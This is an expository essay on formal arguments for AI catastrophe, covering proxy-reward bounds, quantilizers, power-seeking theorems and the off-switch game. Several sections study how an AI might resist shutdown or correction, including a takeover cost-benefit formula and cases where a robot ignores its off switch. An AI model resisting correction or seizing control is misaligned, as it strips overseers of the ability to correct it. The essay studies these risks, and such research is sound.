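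Marklund and colleagues' results concern objectives, but a system may not pursue the objective that developers trained it on. Developers often stop training early and deploy the system with its parameters frozen. The paper points out that such a system isn't explicitly optimising a consequentialist objective after deployment, though it might behave as if it were. The paper leaves open when it would. The theorems describe an ideal agent that knows its environment and always picks the best policy for its proxy objective, so the results apply to a real system only as far as it resembles that agent.

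### A scale for catastrophe

To prove anything about catastrophe, one first has to say how much loss counts as one. Marklund and colleagues measure it between two points: the *baseline value*, $V^{\emptyset}$, of a world in which nobody deploys the agent, and the *orthogonal value*, $V^{\perp}$, of a world that develops without any relation to the designer's preferences. An agent's performance $V$ is *η-catastrophic* if

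$$V \le (1-\eta)\,V^{\emptyset} + \eta\,V^{\perp}.$$

At $\eta = 0$ the agent has only failed to improve on the baseline, while at $\eta = 1$ it has lost the whole difference between the two values. A robot that knocks over a vase has an $\eta$ very close to zero.

They calculate both values for a toy world, a grid of 48 by 48 squares that wraps round at the edges. One square is the most desirable place for the world to be and another is the least, and the influence of each fades with distance. People have already moved the world near the desirable square and would keep moving it closer if left alone. The baseline value is about 7.8, of which 4.1 comes from the good starting position and 3.7 from the improvement still to come. The orthogonal value is 0, because a path unrelated to the two squares gains, on average, as much from one as it loses from the other. An agent that scored 3.9 would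 be halfway between the baseline and orthogonal values.

The paper also considers Minecraft, a game about building with blocks, because a low score on a grid isn't obviously a catastrophe. A player has spent a long time building a city in a world of a billion cells, each holding one of 440 kinds of block. The orthogonal world has to be independent of what the player wants and follow the simplest possible rule, meaning the one with the shortest computer program. Filling every cell with a random block takes 12 symbols of Python, apart from standard opening and closing code. Nobody could describe a beautiful park in 12 symbols, so any world that simple will almost certainly not contain the city. It is just as unlikely to contain the city a malicious agent would build, which is the one the player would hate most. For someone with a phobia, that might be a city of buildings shaped like giant spiders.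 In principle the choice of programming language matters, since somebody could invent one in which the ideal city was the simplest thing to write, but Marklund and colleagues regard such languages as pathological.

The definition averages performance over everything that might happen, so good results in some cases can offset ruin in others. This makes it a poor fit for existential risk. Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of reducing the world to its orthogonal value. If it otherwise leaves things at the baseline, it is 0.1-catastrophic. If it otherwise improves on the baseline by just over a ninth of the gap between the baseline and the orthogonal value, its average is above the baseline and it counts as beneficial, despite a 10% risk of ruin that most people would want to know about.

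*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* uses two slightly different quantities in its theorem. *Contemporary value*, $V_0$, is the best that a policy can do with no information about either people's preferences or the environment. The standard example of such a policy is a randomly initialised neural network. Where random behaviour is harmless, contemporary value is close to baseline value. *Primordial value*, $\bar V$, is the best people can expect when a fully capable agent maximises a reward that contains no such information. It corresponds only roughly to orthogonal value. Marklund and colleagues abandoned an earlier definition of this kind because it depends on what an agent with an unrelated goal would do to the world, which isn't obvious. A low primordial value assumes that such an agent would wreck everything else, which critics of the existential argument doubt.

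### How much a safe objective has to contain

The theorem measures how much information the proxy reward $\hat r$ carries about the true reward $r^*$. This quantity, the *mutual information* $I(r^*;\hat r)$, is a minimum length in bits for the message in which a designer conveys what they want. Suppose the agent's expected performance is to reach at least a safety threshold $V^\dagger$. Theorem 1 shows that, under certain assumptions,

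$$I(r^*;\hat r)\ \ge\ \frac{1}{p}\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(\mathrm{Bern}(V^\dagger)\,\big\|\,\mathrm{Bern}(q)\bigr).$$

Here $q$ is the primordial value plus half its standard deviation, and the safety threshold lies between $q$ and the contemporary value. $\mathrm{Bern}(x)$ is a coin that lands heads with probability $x$, and the KL divergence measures how different the two coins are. The quantity $p$ measures what the agent can achieve. For each outcome, the highest probability with which a capable agent could bring it about on purpose is averaged over all the environments the agent might be in, and $p$ is the largest of these averages.

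With a threshold of 0.5 and $q = 0.01$, the divergence is

$$0.5\log_2\frac{0.5}{0.01} + 0.5\log_2\frac{0.5}{0.99} \approx 2.33 \text{ bits}.$$

If $p$ is one in a million, a safe proxy must carry at least 2.33 million bits, or about 0.3 megabytes, roughly the plain text of a short novel. If $p$ is one in a trillion, it must carry about 0.3 terabytes, or a million short novels. The other inputs matter much less. Cutting $q$ by a factor of ten thousand, from 0.01 to one in a million, raises the divergence only to about 9 bits, whereas cutting $p$ by the same factor multiplies the requirement by ten thousand.

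Even the smaller figure is large compared with the amount of feedback data developers use. The biggest of Aouad and colleagues' experiments used 300,000 comparisons. Each comparison records a choice between two answers, which conveys at most one bit, so together they convey at most 300,000 bits. But a reward model is typically built from a language model trained on a great deal of human writing, so comparisons aren't its only source of information about what people want.

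A simplified version of the proof shows why the bits multiply. Suppose each outcome has a 1% chance of being safe, and all the outcomes are sorted at random into a million groups. Only one group will turn out to be within the agent's reach, and the designer has to write the objective before anyone knows which. The agent will then pick the outcome in that group with the highest proxy score. To reach a threshold of 0.5, the designer therefore has to supply information about all million groups, at an average of 2.33 bits each. Marklund and colleagues compare this to a contingency plan. For the grid, an outcome is a complete record of future prompts, data and logs. They suggest that specifying one outcome might take terabytes and that the plan might need millions or billions of outcomes.

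The simplified version also shows that the safety of random behaviour is an assumption. Marklund and colleagues stipulate that a randomly chosen policy is more likely to be safe than a randomly chosen outcome, and they define the link between policies and outcomes to match. They have reasons for this, such as the example of an untrained robot that just falls over, but those reasons don't come from the mathematics.

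Theorem 1 depends heavily on two further assumptions. The first is that knowing which outcomes are attainable reveals nothing about which of them people would like. This isn't quite true in the real world. As Marklund and colleagues note in the later paper, people have shaped their surroundings to suit themselves and have also evolved to suit their surroundings, which is why they want oxygen and live on a planet that has it. The second assumption is that rewards are independent across outcomes, so learning that a seven-day blackout is terrible would provide no clue about an eight-day blackout.

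### Whether preferences generalise

Marklund and colleagues recognise that independence is a serious limitation, and they relax it in Theorem 2, which groups outcomes into *cells*. People value all outcomes in a cell equally, but the values of different cells are independent. For example, all long blackouts might form one cell. The bound has the same form as before, except that $p$ is now the highest attainability of any cell.

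Marklund and colleagues argue that counting any outcome in a cell as a success, rather than one particular outcome, may not shrink the requirement much. One would expect it to, since a larger target should be easier to hit and so raise $p$. But suppose the environment is deterministic and similar outcomes are equally attainable, so that in any given environment an agent can bring about either every outcome in a cell or none of them. Reaching the cell is then exactly as hard as reaching a single outcome in it, and $p$ does not change.

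That reply works only if there are a great many cells. Whatever the agent does, the result has to fall into one of them. With $N$ cells, at least one must therefore have an average attainability of $1/N$ or more, which means that $1/p$ can't exceed $N$ and

$$\frac{1}{p}\,D_{\mathrm{KL}} \ \le\ N \times D_{\mathrm{KL}}.$$

If people's preferences divide the future into a thousand cells, the theorem can require at most 2,330 bits (about 290 bytes) in the example above. For it to require 0.3 terabytes, there would have to be at least a trillion cells, and knowing the values of all but one would tell you nothing about the last.

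The assumption of equal attainability is also implausible for broad cells. For example, a broad cell might contain all the futures in which the grid stays up and nobody loosens a safety threshold. A capable agent could probably bring about some future in that cell in nearly every environment, but it could almost never bring about one particular future, down to the wording of every prompt and each line of every log, because most of those details depend on other people. Under the assumption, these two probabilities are equal. Marklund and colleagues call their model of generalisation extreme, doubt that it ever holds exactly and leave other forms to future work.

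So the size of the bound depends on how far human preferences follow general patterns, which can't be derived from the theorem. In ordinary life they seem to follow patterns quite well. Someone who has never run a power grid can tell that an eight-day blackout is bad, and current language models usually can too. This suggests few cells and a modest requirement. The best reason to expect a large requirement is that a superintelligence might find outcomes unlike anything people have considered, where familiar patterns don't apply or conflict with each other.

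However, Theorem 1 gives only the least information a safe proxy could contain, so even if that minimum were small, a proxy that met it might not be safe. A reward model might contain a thousand times as much information and still be wrong about the one outcome the agent settles on.

### When the proxy is almost right

Cross and colleagues study that possibility by imagining researchers who can guarantee that an agent's values agree with human values almost everywhere, and who deploy the agent once it meets this standard. They work out whether a catastrophic agent could still meet the standard.

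Their simplest example is a railway junction with two switches. Two trains are approaching, and the agent decides whether each goes straight on or turns. Turning costs time, and if both trains turn they crash.

| Setting of the switches | Value to people | Value to the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
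| Both trains turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The agent's values are correct for three of the four settings, but with enough optimisation it will choose the crash. Cross and colleagues prove this result for any world with finitely many states, provided people don't rate all the states equally or any state as perfect. If the standard allows an error in even one state, a catastrophic proxy can meet it. The number of states doubles with every switch, so 20 switches give just over a million. The researchers would then have to push the error rate below one in a million, which amounts to allowing no errors at all.

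The result is milder if people rate some states as perfect. If going straight were worth 1.0 to people and to the agent, it would tie with the crash in the agent's ranking, and Cross and colleagues would no longer count the agent's values as catastrophic. Their definition covers only values that lead to the worst result for every possible way of optimising, and an optimiser could break this tie by either going straight or crashing.

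In a continuous world, where states shade into one another, only a perfect match with human values is enough. Cross and colleagues prove that some catastrophic proxy would pass even if researchers required the agent's values to differ from human values by more than 0.001 in fewer than one in a billion sampled states. Roughly, such a proxy can be built by adding a very thin spike to the human value function at the worst possible state, so that this state gets the highest score. Random testing would almost never land on the spike, but a strong enough search would find it.

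These theorems establish that catastrophic proxies exist, but Cross and colleagues say the theorems don't show how likely training is to produce one. They describe the spike as not particularly natural and expect that most natural proxies would be well aligned if the standard was strict. Estimating the probability of catastrophe would require knowing how likely training is to produce each possible value function. They consider assuming that training favours simple functions, but the estimate would then depend on what counts as simple.

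Errors scattered at random can also lead to catastrophe. Suppose there are a million states, the best of which is worth 0.9 to people, and the agent values 99.9% of them correctly. The other 1,000 are spread at random and have random scores between 0 and 1. About 100 of these will score above 0.9, so an agent that searches every state will almost certainly choose one of them. Its choice is then effectively a random state, which will probably be tolerable if most states are, but terrible if 99% of them are, even though the agent was right about nearly everything. The outcome therefore depends heavily on Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy's premise that most possible outcomes are nearly worthless. It also depends on the pattern of errors, which isn't random in real reward models.

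Cross and colleagues also fill a gap that Neth found in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem about omitted attributes, by proving a result for proxies that include everything people care about but weigh it differently. An agent with such a proxy ends up on the *Pareto frontier*, the set of states in which no attribute can increase unless another falls. But for any point on that frontier, some proxy of this kind leads to it. In their example, an agent runs a restaurant with a proxy that counts both meals served and customer satisfaction. One point on the frontier has the most meals possible and no satisfaction, and an agent with slightly unlucky weights could end up there.

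Under the theorem, the risk of extinction depends on whether a world without people could lie on the frontier. It could if it contained more of something people value, perhaps wilderness, than any world with people in it. An agent that gave positive weight to both human lives and wilderness could then, in principle, still choose a world with no humans. But if human survival never competed with anything else of value, no proxy of this type could lead to extinction.

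### Limiting the search

All these results concern very strong or unlimited optimisation, which suggests using less of it. Marklund and colleagues prove a result they call *Goldilocks' Law*. It says that, however few bits a designer can convey, the agent can do better than contemporary value with some proxy that fits within those bits and some level of optimisation pressure. The only condition is that the policies that look equally good to someone without information are not all equally good.

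They model optimisation pressure as a number $k$ that gradually shifts probability from an initial distribution $P_0$ towards policies with higher expected proxy reward $\hat f$:

$$P_k(\pi) \propto P_0(\pi)\,e^{k \hat f(\pi)}.$$

Cross and colleagues use the same formula, applied to states, as an example of an optimiser, so it can be used to show what happens in an invented railway network with a million settings. One setting causes a crash and is worth nothing to people. Of the rest, a third are worth 0.9, a third 0.7 and a third 0.4. The agent values every setting correctly except the one that causes the crash, which it scores at 1.0.

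| Optimisation pressure $k$ | Average proxy score | Average value to people | Chance of a crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 1 in a million |
| 10 | 0.873 | 0.873 | 7 in a million |
| 50 | 0.900 | 0.900 | 0.04% |
| 100 | 0.906 | 0.844 | 6% |
| 150 | 0.991 | 0.083 | 91% |
| 200 | 1.000 | 0.001 | 99.9% |

Up to a pressure of about 50, people get nearly everything the network can offer and the risk stays small. The whole loss comes at higher pressures. Someone who saw only the proxy score would see it level off near 0.9 and then climb again, and might well mistake this for a breakthrough.

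Goldilocks' Law guarantees only that some proxy gives an improvement of some size, which is less than the table might suggest. The proxy in the proof is a faint copy of the true reward hidden in random noise. If half the policies are worth 0.4 and half 0.6, and the copy has a tenth of the true reward's strength, the first unit of pressure raises the average by only about 0.001. The proxy a developer actually has may give no improvement. At the original junction, with all four settings equally likely at the start, it is best not to optimise at all, because value to people falls from 0.50 to 0.49 at a pressure of 1 and to 0.44 at a pressure of 3.

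Cross and colleagues suggest going further than early stopping or a penalty for distance, and designing agents that don't maximise anything. They point to the *quantilizer*, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016. It starts from a base distribution of options, such as the things a human worker might do, ranks them by expected utility and picks at random from the top few per cent. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives a formal definition. If $P$ is the base distribution and $s$ the share to keep, the cut-off is

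$$M_s = \inf\{\,M : P(u(x) > M) \le s\,\},$$

and the agent draws from the options above it, making up any shortfall from those exactly at the cut-off.

This limits the harm that a mistaken score can do. Keeping only a share $s$ of the distribution makes any remaining option at most $1/s$ times as likely as before. In the million-setting network, a maximiser would choose the crash every time. A quantilizer that kept the top 1% would cause it once in 10,000 choices, however far the agent overrated it, and the average value to people would still be 0.8999.

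The protection weakens with repeated choices. An agent that made 10,000 such choices would have a 63% chance of causing at least one crash. The risk of a harm that takes several steps can increase even more if the agent quantilizes each step separately, because the factors multiply. If the agent quantilizes at 1% on each step, a three-step disaster could become a million times as likely as it was under the base distribution. Choosing among whole plans avoids this multiplication but requires a base distribution of whole plans. In either case the base distribution has to be safe, and one built from records of human behaviour may not be, because those records include some very bad behaviour.

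The larger drawback is that quantilizing limits what the system can achieve. Suppose one in a billion of the research plans that scientists might write would cure a cancer. A quantilizer that kept the top 1% would pick such a plan at most once in ten million attempts. The method doesn't distinguish unprecedented cures from unprecedented disasters, so it caps the probability of either at 100 times its rate among the scientists' plans. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that limiting capability limits value, and they describe reducing the risk without losing that value as an important open problem. A company that has spent billions on a more capable system is unlikely to settle for one that only matches good human work.

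They suggest giving up the assumption that the objective is fixed in advance. People could correct the agent as they watched it work, and the agent could ask about outcomes it was unsure of and infer people's wishes from its surroundings. This would greatly reduce the burden that Theorem 1 describes. In the simplified version with a million groups, the designer had to provide for every group because any of them might turn out to be attainable. If the designer can wait to see which group is attainable, about 7 bits are enough to identify a safe outcome in it. But people then have to recognise a bad outcome before it happens, and the agent has to let them change its objective.

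## Why a mistaken objective might not be corrected in time

Programmers often release software with mistakes in it, and people mostly cope because somebody notices the mistake and installs a correction. A payroll program that underpays everyone by a pound does nothing to stop an accountant from fixing it. If AI systems were like this, people could correct a mistaken objective after the first bad result, and only a failure too sudden or too large to repair would threaten humanity.

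The last step of the existential argument is that a capable system might prevent people from correcting its objective. If people switch off a system or give it a new objective, it will usually achieve less of its current one. A system that is good at finding ways to achieve its objective may therefore find that avoiding correction helps. It wouldn't need a survival instinct or any dislike of people to do this.

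### Goals that help with other goals

An *instrumental goal* is something an agent pursues because it helps with other goals. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), Stephen Omohundro argued that machines with very different goals would tend to share several instrumental ones, such as protecting themselves, keeping their goals unchanged and gaining resources. He called these tendencies "drives" and expected them to appear unless something counteracted them. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) quotes Russell's summary of the point about survival: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". A robot told to fetch coffee could have this reason to stay switched on even if it were indifferent to its own existence.

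Bostrom generalised the idea in his *instrumental convergence thesis*. Some things would help an agent achieve its goal across a wide range of goals and situations, so he infers that a broad range of intelligent agents would probably pursue them. He lists survival, keeping the same goal, better thinking, better technology and more resources. If the orthogonality thesis is true, people can't predict a machine's final goal from its intelligence, but they may still be able to predict that it will pursue these things. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, imagined a machine that has to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, and turns the planet and everyone on it into computing equipment to do so.

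Of these items, keeping the same goal bears most directly on correction. Suppose a machine's goal is to make paperclips, and its owners decide they would rather have staples. Once they rewrite its goal, it will stop making paperclips. Judged by its current goal, that is about as bad as being scrapped, even if the machine understands perfectly well that its owners want staples.

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, argue that being rational about means does not require an agent to keep its goals. It requires the agent to take the steps its goals call for, and an agent that gives up a goal no longer has it, so it isn't failing to do anything its goals call for. This may well be right about an agent that changes its own goal, but it is less reassuring when people try to change the goal, because the agent still has the old goal while it can stop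 them.

### What Turner and colleagues proved

For about a decade, the case for instrumental convergence was informal, and sceptics suspected its proponents of projecting human instincts onto machines. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) developed the first formal theory of the subject. They model the world as a finite set of states. In each state, an agent chooses an action, which leads to other states with fixed probabilities. A reward function $R$ assigns every state a number. The discount rate $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. At 0 the agent looks only one step ahead, and close to 1 it cares about the distant future almost as much as the present.

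Write $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ for the most reward an agent could expect to collect from state $s$ onwards. Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as how well an agent could do from there on average, over many possible reward functions:

$$\mathrm{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R}\bigl[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\bigr].$$

The subtraction removes the reward for the state the agent is already in, and the fraction in front stops the total from growing without limit. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, an agent that is permanently switched off stays in one state, whose average reward is 1/2. An agent that can settle in either of two states will choose the better one, which averages 2/3. With $n$ such states, the average is $n/(n+1)$. Power in this sense means having options, and it need not involve power over anyone.

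An invented example shows how the main proof by Turner and colleagues works. An agent cares only about its average reward over an unlimited future and has to settle in one of ten states, one of which is being switched off. If each state has a different reward, then across all the ways of reassigning those rewards among the states, being switched off gets the highest reward in exactly one-tenth. In the other nine-tenths, the best policy avoids it. Turner and colleagues prove more generally that in environments with the right symmetries, where one set of options contains a copy of another, at least as many reassignments favour the larger set as favour the smaller one.

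"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" applies this result to the video game Pac-Man without its usual scoring. A player who dies immediately can reach only the "game over" state, while a player who stays alive can still reach thousands of other lasting outcomes. Most reward functions therefore make it best not to die immediately, including many that have nothing to do with Pac-Man. This answers the objection that the argument projects human instincts onto machines, because the mathematics does not assume any instincts.

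Turner and colleagues caution that their results don't prove that superintelligent machines will seek power. The theorems describe optimal policies in a world with finitely many states, all of which the agent can observe. Training rarely produces optimal policies, and in most real tasks the agent can observe only part of the world. The shutdown result also concerns agents that care about the long run. An agent that looks only one step ahead has no general reason to protect its later options.

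An optimal agent doesn't always move to the state with the most power. In one small environment from the paper, going north keeps three final states open, while going north-east keeps only two of the same three. The state to the north has more power, 3/4 against 2/3, but north-east is the better move for two-thirds of reward functions, because going north would be a detour.

"Most" also counts every reassignment of the rewards equally, whereas designers usually try to specify a good reward, as Turner and colleagues acknowledge. They add that it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking, but this is a judgement, not part of the proof. They only conjecture that far-sighted agents would tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense, and they say that nobody yet formally understands when power-seeking disempowers others.

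Later work has tried to extend the theory from optimal agents to trained ones. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, includes a chapter that does this for learned policies. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes a formal argument by Krakovna and Kramár from 2023 that an agent that learns one of the goals compatible with its training is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. But a proof about the whole set of compatible goals doesn't establish which of them training tends to produce, and the CoinRun agent showed that developers need to know this.

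### From useful to worth pursuing

Much of the case for existential risk has depended on these theoretical arguments. In *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, Hadshar (2023) found no public examples of misaligned power-seeking by AI systems, but she did find what she considered strong conceptual arguments and formal proofs. Philosophers have since examined those arguments closely, and several doubt that they support the conclusion.

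In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow objects to the inference in Bostrom's thesis. He argues that something can be valuable to have without being rational to pursue. Gallow would find a billion dollars useful, but he is unlikely to pursue it, because he values the time it would take more than the money and would probably fail. Similarly, a machine whose only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible would be irrational to build up resources first, because that would delay the milk.

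Gallow then grants his opponents the large assumption that a superintelligence gets its desires at random from all possible desires, and works out what it would tend to choose. He counts a choice as favoured if the machine picks it from $n$ options with a probability above $1/n$. He finds that the machine favours choices that leave less to chance, preserve its desires or give it more choices later. He finds no general bias towards survival, self-improvement, technology or resources, and concludes that his results at best weakly support Bostrom's view that catastrophe is the default outcome.

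Such a bias can be weak. In an invented case, a machine has three options, one with a certain result and two that are each a fifty-fifty gamble between two results. If the value it places on each of the five results is an independent draw from the same bell curve, it chooses the certain option about 37% of the time, compared with 33% if there were no bias. The bias towards options that leave more choices for later can be much larger, as the example with ten final states shows, but Gallow points out that having more choices isn't the same as surviving or gaining power over others.

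Sharadin (2024), in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, adds that the thesis needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal. For example, a bigger workshop makes you more likely to get a chair than no workshop does, but perhaps less likely than ordering one. Sharadin argues that existing accounts don't support the dangerous version of the thesis.

A defender of instrumental convergence can reply to Gallow that nobody expects companies to build machines with random desires. Companies want systems that run projects in the outside world for weeks or years, and money, computing power and uninterrupted operation help with nearly all such projects. The goals of real machines may therefore converge more than random ones would. In *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, Fourie (2025) similarly treats the tendencies to seek resources and avoid interruption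 as structural features of systems with long-term ends. On his view, people will have to manage these tendencies because they can't engineer them away. But a defender who replaces random goals with trained ones must also accept whatever else training brings, which might include an aversion to harming people.

That possibility is central to David Thorstad's objections in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026). He thinks the existential argument needs a claim he calls *Catastrophic Goal Pursuit*, which is that a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue some instrumental goals so far that, if they succeeded, they would permanently disempower humanity. Thorstad would find more money useful for many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

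A machine with slightly wrong goals, such as Thorstad's example of one that cares a little too much about people drinking green tea, might have similar scruples. For misalignment to lead to catastrophe, the machine would have to care far too little about human disempowerment, or care so much about something else that it outweighed any concern for people. Thorstad doubts that today's methods lead to errors this large. He told GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. The answer shows that the model took into account more than its literal instruction, but a reply to a hypothetical question is weak evidence about what a more powerful system would do.

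He also makes three objections to using Turner and colleagues' theorems. One is that they concern the wrong premise. An agent determined to disempower humanity would resist shutdown, but this doesn't make an agent likely to have that goal. If power means being well placed to achieve one's goals, an agent that wants to save the whales seeks power too.

In another objection, Thorstad replaces the single "off" state with Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can never leave and where it only does harmless things such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, then by the same counting argument most reward functions favour going there, and engineers could make machines safe just by telling them about it. But if a sophisticated machine would treat all the sheep-counting states as much the same, the number of states doesn't matter, and "off" being a single state proves little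 about shutdown.

Thorstad's last objection is that an agent acts on the values it has, not on reassignments of them. In his example, he could help an old lady across the road, or rob, blackmail or murder her. Most reassignments of his values would favour a crime, but it isn't luck that he doesn't commit one, because nothing in his upbringing made those other values likely.

The objections to counting seem right, so the theorems provide little evidence about which goals a trained machine will have. But the coffee argument survives because it doesn't rely on counting. If a machine has a goal in the outside world and can advance it only while running, being shut down is a setback, however many states are used to describe shutdown. A paperclip maximiser would have no reason to choose Dreamland, because going there would produce no paperclips.

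The complaint about the wrong premise is strongest against arguments that try to derive a catastrophe from instrumental convergence alone. The five-step argument uses convergence only in its last step, to explain why a system that already has a mistaken objective might resist correction. It also requires only one such system, not a wide range of them. But Thorstad's point about degree still applies, because a machine might prefer not to be switched off and still do nothing drastic to prevent it.

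A rough calculation separates the reasons why it might hold back. Let $G$ be how much a machine would gain, by its own standards, from taking control instead of continuing under supervision. Let $D$ be how bad it considers disempowering people, $p$ its chance of success and $L$ its loss if it tries and fails. Taking control is then worth attempting only if

$$p\,(G - D) > (1-p)\,L.$$

$G$ is tiny for the milk robot. The would-be billionaire has a small $p$, and the attempt itself is costly. Thorstad's refusal to rob a bank depends on a large $D$. Suppose $G$ is 100, $L$ is 10 and the machine doesn't care about people at all, so $D$ is zero. It makes the attempt only if its chance of success is above about 9%. If $D$ is 150, it doesn't make the attempt, whatever its chance of success.

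Fear of failure therefore restrains a machine less as it becomes more capable, whereas concern for people could restrain it at any level of capability. Christian Tarsney's conclusion in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) fits this calculation, although he wrote before Thorstad's paper. He finds some truth in the claim that power is a convergent goal. The claim may not predict much, because people often can't tell which of an agent's options gives it more power without knowing what it wants. But he finds convergence more predictive for agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power.

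Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne are sympathetic to the idea that machines might want power, but not enough to seek human extinction. They compare such machines with nation-states, which seek power but don't obliterate all their competitors, perhaps because they give some weight to the welfare of people elsewhere. But the comparison is ambiguous, because states also hold back for fear of retaliation. A machine that no longer had to fear retaliation would be restrained only by any concern it had for human welfare. Whether it had that concern would depend on what its training had taught it to care about, which is the issue in the argument's second step.

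### The off-switch game

Russell proposes to solve this by building machines that achieve their own objectives better when they accept correction. Such a machine would try to give people what they want, but it would be uncertain what that is and would treat their behaviour as evidence. Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues analyse the idea with a simple game between a human and a robot.

The robot has a plan and three choices. It can carry out the plan at once, bypassing the human, switch itself off, or propose the plan and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off. The robot aims to do what is best for the human but is uncertain how good the plan is. Suppose it assigns an 80% chance to the plan being worth 10 to the human and a 20% chance to it being worth −20.

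| Robot's choice | Result if the plan is good | Result if the plan is bad | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 10 | −20 | 4 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Propose the plan and wait | 10 | 0 | 8 |

Waiting for the human's decision is best because the human allows the plan only if it is good. The robot doesn't need a separate rule against disabling its off switch, since disabling it would lose useful information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the human always chooses correctly, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot assigns some probability to the plan being good and some to its being bad.

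The result depends on how the robot interprets the off switch. If it regarded the human's decision as random, waiting would only make a good plan less likely to happen. For example, if the human decides by tossing a coin, waiting is worth 2, while acting at once is still worth 4.

A robot that is certain the plan is worth 10 gets 10 whether it acts or waits, so it gains nothing by waiting for a perfect human. If the human makes any mistakes at all, it does better by acting. For the uncertain robot, suppose the human makes the wrong decision with probability $e$, whether the plan is good or bad. Waiting is then worth

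$$0.8 \times 10\,(1-e) \;-\; 0.2 \times 20\,e \;=\; 8 - 12e,$$

which is more than 4 only if $e$ is below one-third. Above that, the robot expects to serve the human better by ignoring her.

A machine would sometimes be right to keep a person from switching it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. They say it would be irresponsible to show the toddler a big red off switch, since the car has little uncertainty about what it should do and the toddler is a poor judge of its driving. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) studies a version in which the human sends a message about her preferences and the robot estimates them from it. In this version too, the robot never disables its off switch if the human is fully rational. If her rationality is limited, it leaves the switch alone only when it is uncertain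 about her preferences.

The amount of uncertainty matters a great deal. Keep the same payoffs, but let $q$ be the probability that the robot gives to the plan being bad. Waiting beats acting only if the human's error rate is below

$$e^* = \frac{20q}{10(1-q)+20q}.$$

| Robot's probability that the plan is bad | Expected value of acting at once | Human error rate at which the robot stops deferring |
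|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 33% |
| 5% | 8.5 | 9.5% |
| 1% | 9.7 | 2% |
| 0.1% | 9.97 | 0.2% |

A robot that is 99% sure of its plan defers only to a human who is right more than 98% of the time, and few people judge complicated proposals that reliably.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a similar trade-off for a robot whose belief about the plan's value $U$ is a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. If $\pi(U)$ is the probability that the human allows a plan of value $U$, the advantage of waiting over the robot's next-best choice is

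$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[\pi'(U)\bigr] - |\mu|\,\Pr(C),$$

where $C$ is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how closely the human's decisions follow the plan's real value. The second is what overruling would cost if it happened at random. With a mean of 4, a standard deviation of 12 and a human who never errs, waiting is worth about 3.1 more than acting. If the robot learns enough to reduce the standard deviation to 3, the advantage falls to about 0.13.

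Designers can't solve this just by making a robot extremely uncertain about what people want. A robot that has no idea what they want can't tell which plans are worth proposing, and it may switch itself off when it should help. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that making a robot more uncertain than its evidence warrants reduces its value to the human, and that the loss is greater when the robot has more actions to choose from. A company that gave its product a stronger incentive to accept correction would therefore make it less useful, and the loss would probably be greatest for systems that do the most complicated work.

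### When uncertainty isn't enough

The off-switch game also requires the robot to be uncertain about the right things. The game is based on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), a broader model in which the robot learns a reward that only the human knows. The robot starts with a *prior*, a set of probabilities for what people might want, which somebody has to supply. Ryan Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018) showed that if programmers make mistakes when setting up the possible rewards, the robot can lose its incentive to obey a shutdown command.

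The invented numbers show how this could happen. Suppose the plan is actually bad, but the robot's prior gives this a probability of only 1%. It knows that the human makes the wrong decision 10% of the time, and it sees her reach for the switch. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the plan is bad rises to

$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.9}{0.01 \times 0.9 + 0.99 \times 0.1} \approx 8.3\%.$$

The robot still values the plan at 7.5 and concludes that she has probably made a mistake. A robot that had started with a 20% probability that the plan was bad would have raised it to 69% and accepted the shutdown. If the robot had started out certain that the plan wasn't bad, no amount of protest would have changed its estimate.

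Developers turn to uncertainty because they can't write down what people want, but they then have to write down a sensible range of things people might want and a model of how people err, which brings back the original problem. Armstrong and Mindermann's poker example showed that behaviour alone can't separate someone's wishes from her mistakes, so a robot can't tell from behaviour alone whether a person reaching for the off switch is making a mistake. A broad range should be easier to specify than one exact objective, but an error in it does the most damage when the human is trying to correct the robot. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* assumes that the human and the robot both know the prior, and acknowledges that this is unlikely in practice.

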